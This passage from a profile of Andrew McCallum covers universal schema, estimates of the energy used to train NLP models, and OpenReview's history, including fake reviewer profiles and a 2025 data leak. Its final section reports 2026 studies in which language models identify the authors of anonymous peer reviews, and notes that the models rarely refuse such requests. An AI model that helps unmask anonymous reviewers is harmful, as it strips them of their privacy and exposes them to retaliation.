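|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz, Leeds | yes | yes | | yes |
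| Tanaka, Kyoto | yes | | | yes |
| Okafor, Lagos | yes | yes | | ? |
| Novak, Prague | | | yes | ? |

A blank cell means only that no text or database has supplied the fact. Similarly, most customers of film recommendation services have rated few films, so the services predict the missing ratings from those of customers with similar tastes. Okafor and Lagos resemble Ruiz and Leeds, so universal schema predicts that Lagos employs Okafor.

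To do this, the program gives every row and every column a short list of numbers, called a vector. The probability that relation r holds for pair p is

P = σ(u_p · v_r), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and σ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vectors so that known facts score higher than blank cells. Columns that are true of the same pairs, such as "is a professor at" and "employs", end up with similar vectors.

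Suppose that training has produced (1.5, −0.4) for "employs", (2, 0.5) for Okafor and Lagos, and (−1, 2) for Novak and Prague. The sum for Okafor is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, which gives a probability of 0.94. For Novak it is −1.5 − 0.8 = −2.3, which gives 0.09. The program produces these probabilities without anyone specifying that professors are employees or that a lawsuit is poor evidence of a job.

An early version of the work, *Latent Relation Representations for Universal Schemas* (2013), tested a table with about 4,000 columns. Some came from Freebase, a large public knowledge base, and the rest were patterns from text. The systems ranked possible Freebase facts, and a perfect score was 1. Three earlier methods scored 0.48, 0.52 and 0.57. The vectors alone scored 0.66, and combining them with two other models raised the score to 0.69. Universal schema could also predict the text patterns, which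 the earlier methods could not. A user could therefore ask who lectures at a university even if no database had a "lectures at" relation.

The original design learned a separate vector for each pair, so it had none for a pair it had never seen. In *Row-less Universal Schema* (2016), Patrick Verga and McCallum removed these stored row vectors and built a pair's vector from the columns known to be true of it. The original design also treated "lectures at" and "often lectures at" as unrelated columns. *Multilingual Relation Extraction using Compositional Universal Schema* (2015), by Verga, McCallum and three others, used a neural network that processes a phrase word by word, so that similar phrases get similar vectors. *Multi-facet Universal Schema* (2021) gave each phrase several vectors instead of one. This helps with a phrase like "X, from Y", which may mean that X was born in Y or only that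 X lives there.

### The energy used to train language models

Neural networks of this kind kept growing, and researchers began to study the resources they used. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and McCallum, all at UMass, estimated the electricity use, financial cost and carbon emissions of training language models.

They ran four well-known models for up to a day each and repeatedly sampled the power that the processors drew. For the length of a complete training run, they relied on the times and hardware that the models' developers had reported. The energy in kilowatt-hours is then

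E = 1.58 × t × (p_c + p_r + g·p_g) / 1000

where t is the training time in hours, and p_c, p_r and p_g are the power in watts of the main processors, the memory and one graphics processor (GPU). The number of GPUs is g. The factor 1.58 adds cooling and other overheads at an average data centre. Each kilowatt-hour counted as 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide, the US average. The larger version of the Transformer, a network for translation, drew about 1,515 watts for 84 hours. That comes to 201 kilowatt-hours and 192 pounds.

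The paper's best-known emissions estimate is 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons), about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel. It covers a neural architecture search at Google, not the training of an ordinary model. In the search, a program tried many possible designs to find a better Transformer. Strubell and colleagues took the reported number of training steps and assumed that each required as much computation as a step in training the full-size model.

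In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues showed that this assumption was wrong. The search had tested its designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best. For an average organisation, the estimate was 18.7 times too high. Google's efficient chips and data centres widened the gap to a factor of 88, and the actual emissions were about 3.2 tons. Most of the team worked at Google, and one member, David So, had led the search. Google therefore had an interest in the answer, but the team also had access to details that outsiders could not easily have found in the published paper. The team also objected to press reports that had presented the figure as the emissions from training a single model. A search happens once, and others can reuse the result. They calculated that using the improved design in one later chatbot saved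 about 15 times the emissions of the search.

The correction does not affect the part of the 2019 paper that is based on the laboratory's own records. Strubell had kept the logs from developing an award-winning program for analysing sentences. A paper that reported only the final training run would leave out nearly all the computing used to develop the program. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours and would have cost $52 to $175 on rented machines. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over about six months, or roughly 60 GPUs running constantly, at an estimated rental cost of $103,000 to $350,000.

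Models soon grew much larger. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, in 2020, used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost twice the mistaken estimate for the search. These figures cover only training, and the models were much smaller than today's. Patterson and colleagues noted that most companies already used more energy to run their models than to train them.

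Strubell and colleagues made three recommendations. Researchers should report how long a model takes to train and how much its results depend on the settings chosen beforehand. Governments should pay for shared computing centres for universities, because renting machines costs more and favours groups that already have money. Buying the hardware for the sentence-analysis project would have cost about $145,000, roughly half the price of renting it on demand. Finally, industry and universities should prioritise efficient hardware and algorithms. Patterson and colleagues endorsed the calls for better reporting and for judging research partly by its efficiency. Their main addition was that developers should measure energy use themselves, because the error over the search showed that even a careful outside estimate could be badly wrong.

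### Institutions and honours

The UMass Center for Data Science, which McCallum founded in 2015, partly funded the energy paper. According to his 2018 CV, he was mainly responsible for more than $25 million in new funding for the center and led an effort to add 15 faculty positions. One of the center's largest partnerships was with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, which made an initial grant of $5.5 million in 2018. The project was to build a map of scientific knowledge from millions of biomedical papers, so that researchers could find relevant work outside their own fields. This was IESL's old aim on a much larger scale. The project also helped fund the work on universal schema.

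McCallum describes himself as the center's director in the bio-sketch on his university web page, but the latest event it mentions is from 2019. He reportedly also joined Google Research in 2020, while remaining a professor at UMass.

From 2013 to 2017 he was president of the International Machine Learning Society, which runs the International Conference on Machine Learning. He had been the conference's program co-chair in 2008 and general chair in 2012. Attendance at the conference grew from about 700 to more than 3,000 during his presidency, while the whole field was expanding quickly. He became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2009 and of the Association for Computing Machinery in 2017, although his CV dates the second fellowship to 2018.

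## OpenReview, 2013 to 2026

McCallum's work on Cora and Rexa dealt with papers that were already published. In 2013, the year he became president of the society that runs the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), he turned to how papers get published. At most journals and conferences, a few researchers in the field review each submission, and editors or program chairs use the reviews to decide what to accept. In *Open Scholarship and Peer Review* (2013), Soergel, Saunders and McCallum objected that this system keeps a paper from its readers until someone has judged it. That made sense when printing and distribution were expensive, but on the web it mostly slows research down.

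McCallum and his colleagues proposed separating publication from evaluation. Authors would make a paper public as soon as possible, and a journal or conference could endorse it later. McCallum's group expected faster and more open reviewing to help science, but admitted they did not know which rules would best serve both the pace of research and the fair treatment of researchers. The answer probably varied by field, since physicists had long shared unreviewed papers while biologists worried about rivals publishing first. The group therefore wanted a system that let each community set its own rules and study the results. Computer science suited such experiments because it has many conferences, each free to choose a different policy.

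### Who sees what, and when

"Open peer review" could mean that authors learn their reviewers' names, that a journal publishes signed reviews, or that anyone can discuss anonymous reviews before a decision. Soergel and colleagues suggested describing a policy by who has access to what information, and when. Open access, for instance, means that the general public can read the final manuscript from the day of publication. Some rules also make access conditional, for example on a fee or the author's consent.

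Their prototype, OpenReview.net, implemented such rules as messages. A "License" lets its recipient read a document, such as a paper or review, and an "Identity License" reveals an anonymous person's identity to its recipient. Organisers can set a policy by deciding who receives each permission and when.

One policy they thought worth testing makes a paper public immediately but keeps the reviewing double-blind, so that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. With the prototype's messages, it would work roughly like this:

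| Moment | Message sent to everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors submit the paper | License for the paper | Anyone can read it, but without the authors' names |
| A reviewer submits a review | License for the review | Anyone can read and discuss it, but without the reviewer's name |
| The chairs announce a decision | Identity Licenses for authors and reviewers | All the names become public |

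Authors might hesitate to release work without their names on it, but in this scheme the conference holds the names and can later confirm who submitted the paper. A conventional double-blind conference could use the same messages but send the License for a submission only to the reviewers and chairs, and send one to the public if the chairs accepted the paper. Soergel and colleagues wanted organisers to be able to choose the public version, but were not recommending it.

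### Risks of openness and the first trial

They also doubted that complete openness was the right goal. Reviewers with unpopular opinions might fear for their careers, and younger ones might fear retribution for a negative review. Reputation, power, and bias over gender, nationality or institution could distort judgements. Authors who released results early might lose credit for what others built on them, and unmoderated comments might be poor or turn into quarrels. They noted that at least some of these problems affect closed reviewing too.

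They expected that hiding authors' names from reviewers would reduce gender bias. Others argued for signed reviews instead, because these would expose unfair reviewers. Critics replied that the bias is largely unconscious and shared by whole communities, so exposing a few individuals would not end it.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tried the prototype in 2013. Authors first posted their papers under their own names on arXiv, a public server that does not require peer review. The prototype published each review as soon as it came in. It hid the reviewer's name from the authors and the public, but not from the paper's other reviewers. Reviewers could read one another's reviews only after finishing their own. Anyone could comment, but not anonymously, a rule the program chairs and developers had debated at length.

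The conference received 67 papers and 178 reviews. Authors posted 119 responses, and anonymous reviewers added 19 follow-up comments. Participants left 20 comments on papers they had neither written nor reviewed. People with no connection to the conference commented on nine papers, and one found an important mistake in a proof, which led to a revision. Very few comments arrived after the chairs announced their decisions.

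The organisers called the experiment an "unmitigated success", although they had chosen the policy themselves and a survey of participants was still under way. Outsiders sometimes contributed something valuable, but the trial did not compare the policy with another, so it could not show whether open reviews led to better decisions. The prototype did not yet let organisers configure their own rules, so the trial did not test that idea either.

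### Growth and the OpenReview Foundation

On February 8, 2019, the nonprofit Code for Science and Society announced that it had become OpenReview's fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money on the project's behalf. In the announcement, *Welcome and Congratulations to OpenReview!*, McCallum wrote that peer review was "ripe for a revolution" because its procedures dated from the days of paper and post. He wanted communities to experiment with "who gets to see what when", which was the idea of the 2013 paper.

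The announcement also reported a three-year, $1.8 million grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The grant focused more on knowledge bases of science, the subject of McCallum's laboratory, than on reviewing. The two overlap in practice because matching thousands of papers with suitable reviewers requires information about what each person has worked on, and which people are too close to an author to judge fairly because they have been colleagues, co-authors, or student and adviser.

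The Sloan Foundation granted a further $699,936 in 2021, with McCallum as the investigator. The grant was to add live discussion to the site for reviewers deliberating over papers and for audiences at talks. The foundation's *Code for Science and Society* (2021) describes OpenReview as already the standard platform for many major conferences in artificial intelligence.

OpenReview later got its own organisation, the OpenReview Foundation. It was formed in 2024 and has its legal home in Delaware, according to Siviq's *Openreview Foundation*, which reproduces the Foundation's first tax return. McCallum is its president. The return lists four other board members: Kamal Nigam, who had built Cora with McCallum; Melisa Bok; Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, as secretary; and Alina Beygelzimer, as treasurer.

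The Foundation took in $1.63 million in 2024, nearly all of it in contributions, and spent $22,168. It had no employees and paid none of its officers, although its return lists Bok as working 40 hours a week and McCallum ten. The fiscal sponsor still held $1.23 million of the Foundation's assets and was presumably still paying for the site's daily operation.

Pineau, Precup and colleagues (2025) report in *A Message from AI Research Leaders* that OpenReview supported more than 1,300 conferences and workshops in 2025 and handled over 278,000 submissions, more than arXiv received that year. ICLR had grown from 67 papers in the trial to 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. That conference had 18,054 reviewers, according to ICLR's retrospective, so no program chair could know more than a small fraction of them.

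### Fake reviewers

*Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025), which McCallum co-wrote, describes 94 fake profiles that OpenReview's staff uncovered in investigations in 2024 and 2025. The researchers behind them signed up to review under the names and publication records of real colleagues, then tried to get assigned to their own papers. Those who succeeded wrote favourable reviews. Some created several false reviewers to improve their chances, and others traded favours with an accomplice.

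OpenReview had checked the email address on all 94 profiles by sending a link that the owner had to click. Clicking the link proves that someone controls the address, but not who they are. Reputable universities had issued 92 of the addresses, and the other two belonged to institutions that no longer existed. Many universities let members and visitors create additional addresses, and in many of these cases the impostor had used one that resembled another person's name. Requiring university addresses would not have stopped the fraud, and it would have excluded legitimate reviewers who don't have one. An impostor who escaped notice could also return the next year, because many conferences reuse their reviewer lists.

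Shah and colleagues mainly propose tying reviewers to their earlier papers, for example by checking that the same account submitted both the papers and the review. An established researcher could vouch for a newcomer who has no earlier papers, and would face consequences if the newcomer cheated. Shah and colleagues also recommend closer scrutiny of profiles created shortly before a deadline, better detection of duplicates and some randomness in assigning papers. They want universities to watch for addresses that imitate other people's names and to let outsiders verify who owns an address. OpenReview had already adopted several of the recommendations.

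The 94 profiles are only those the staff caught, so the actual number could be higher. Shah and colleagues do not report how many papers the impostors reviewed or whether any papers were accepted because of them. They point out that making profiles public helps other researchers notice false ones.

### The leak of November 2025

After identity theft that exploited trust between people, a problem in OpenReview's own software exposed names that the site was supposed to keep secret.

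According to ICLR's account of the incident, its organisers learned at 10:09 am US Eastern time on November 27, 2025, of a flaw that could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision). They alerted OpenReview immediately, and it fixed the flaw by 11:10. An hour later the organisers heard that a data set with details of 10,000 ICLR submissions was already circulating. They asked the sites hosting it to take it down, and by December 1 all the public copies they knew of were offline.

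The flaw was fixed quickly, but it had been in the software for about three weeks, since authors began answering their reviews. ICLR received reports that people might have used it as early as November 11. The data covered 45% of the conference's papers. Early on November 28, the organisers found that someone had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe several reviewers, and some authors and reviewers attempted to collude.

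ICLR froze the discussions and restored every review and score to its state before the discussion period. It also gave every paper a new area chair, so that nobody who had seen the leaked names would know whom to pressure. The new area chairs had to read the existing discussion and estimate how it would have ended. The organisers judged that starting again with new reviewers, though simpler in principle, would create an unreasonable amount of work and disrupt other conferences.

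Authors who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase and had to rely on the new area chair to take the exchange into account. ICLR later found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. The finding is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it can't show whether particular papers would otherwise have received the same decision.

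OpenReview attributed the incident to a vulnerability in its API, the interface other programs use to exchange data with the site, in a statement quoted in Atoms' *openreview leak 2025*. The flaw affected all the conferences that OpenReview hosted. After analysing its server logs, OpenReview told the organisers of ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, that the effect there was very minor compared with ICLR. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) adds that reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews by then. The parent society, ACL, warned that anyone who used or shared the names could have their papers rejected and be banned for several years. OpenReview and ICLR identified and banned the person who had spread the ICLR data.

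Soergel and colleagues had argued in 2013 for one system serving many venues, partly so that a paper's history could follow it from one venue to the next. The leak showed that in such a system a single permissions error can affect every conference at once.

### Money and staff after the leak

Within weeks, the NeurIPS Foundation, which runs another of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave $500,000. NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* refers to the leak and lists the gift's purposes as a larger team, stronger security and better protection against manipulation. On December 18, Pineau and colleagues pledged a combined $1 million of their own money. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Ng and Fernando Pereira, McCallum's co-author on the 2001 conditional random fields paper. Earlier in the year, before the leak, ICLR had committed to doubling its regular contribution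 (ICLR, 2025).

Pineau and colleagues called OpenReview "chronically underfunded" and said its staff was less than a third the size of arXiv's. The two December commitments nearly equalled the contributions the Foundation recorded for all of 2024, but they were one-off sums, and a larger team has to be paid every year.

In 2026 the Foundation was recruiting a senior engineer for "platform integrity". Most of the leading AI conferences used its platform, but Tech Jobs for Good's *Open Review Foundation Jobs* lists the organisation as having fewer than ten employees.

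### Identifying reviewers from their writing

The text of reviews also threatens anonymity, and more engineers cannot do much about that, though they can repair software. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* showed in January 2026 that language models could pick out anonymous reviews by the same person from pools of thousands far more often than chance. This links a person's reviews without revealing their name. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models also identified who wrote a scientific text, choosing correctly among experts in closely related fields 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

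Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, studied how anonymous reviewers could be identified when a conference publishes papers, reviews and authors' replies together. Many reviewers also submit papers to the same conference, so matching a review to the reviewer's own submission narrows the reviewer's identity to that paper's few authors. Their program compares the technical content of a review with each paper and its authors' reply. It also compares the writing style of the review and the reply, after masking technical terms so that a shared topic is not mistaken for a shared style. A language model then rereads the 20 best candidates.

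Wang and Luo tested the program on signed reviews from the F1000 publishing platform, with the names removed, because double-blind conferences do not reveal who wrote each review. For each of 298 reviews, the program had to find the reviewer's paper among a median of 414 candidates. It ranked the right paper first in 34.6% of cases, or 56.4% with a stronger language model. Random guessing would have been right 0.5% of the time. The test was somewhat easier than identifying reviewers at a conference, because the reviewer's paper was always among the candidates, whereas some conference reviewers have not submitted anything.

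A study from November 2026 needed no candidates at all. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave language models a single review and asked who had written it. The models had no web access and no writing samples for comparison. The reviews came from ICML 2020, and neither their text nor their authors' names had ever been public. A Chinese news report, 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, explains that one of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had been a program co-chair of that conference. It gives these results for 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people:

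| Model | Developer | Reviews with the correct reviewer named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |

The reviews were private, so the models could not have memorised them from the web. Claude Fable 5.2 did about as well on 398 private reviews from other conferences, naming 56% of the reviewers.

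The risk of being identified varies widely. Desai and colleagues found that a model's success at naming a writer depends on how much of that person's writing was probably in its training data. On public reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 named 78% of the reviewers it described as very familiar. Across all the kinds of text in the study, it named fewer than 2% of the writers it described as completely unfamiliar. Young researchers, whose fear of retribution Soergel and colleagues singled out in 2013, may therefore be harder to identify than senior ones, at least until they publish more.

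OpenReview's permissions can't prevent this kind of identification, because anyone allowed to read a review, including the paper's authors, can give it to a model. Desai and colleagues report that models rarely refuse such requests and that deleting one's online writing does not remove it from existing models. Having an AI rewrite a review before submission helps only partly. Wang and Luo likewise found that their program could still link reviews to papers after rewriting suppressed the reviewer's style, because the technical content remained.
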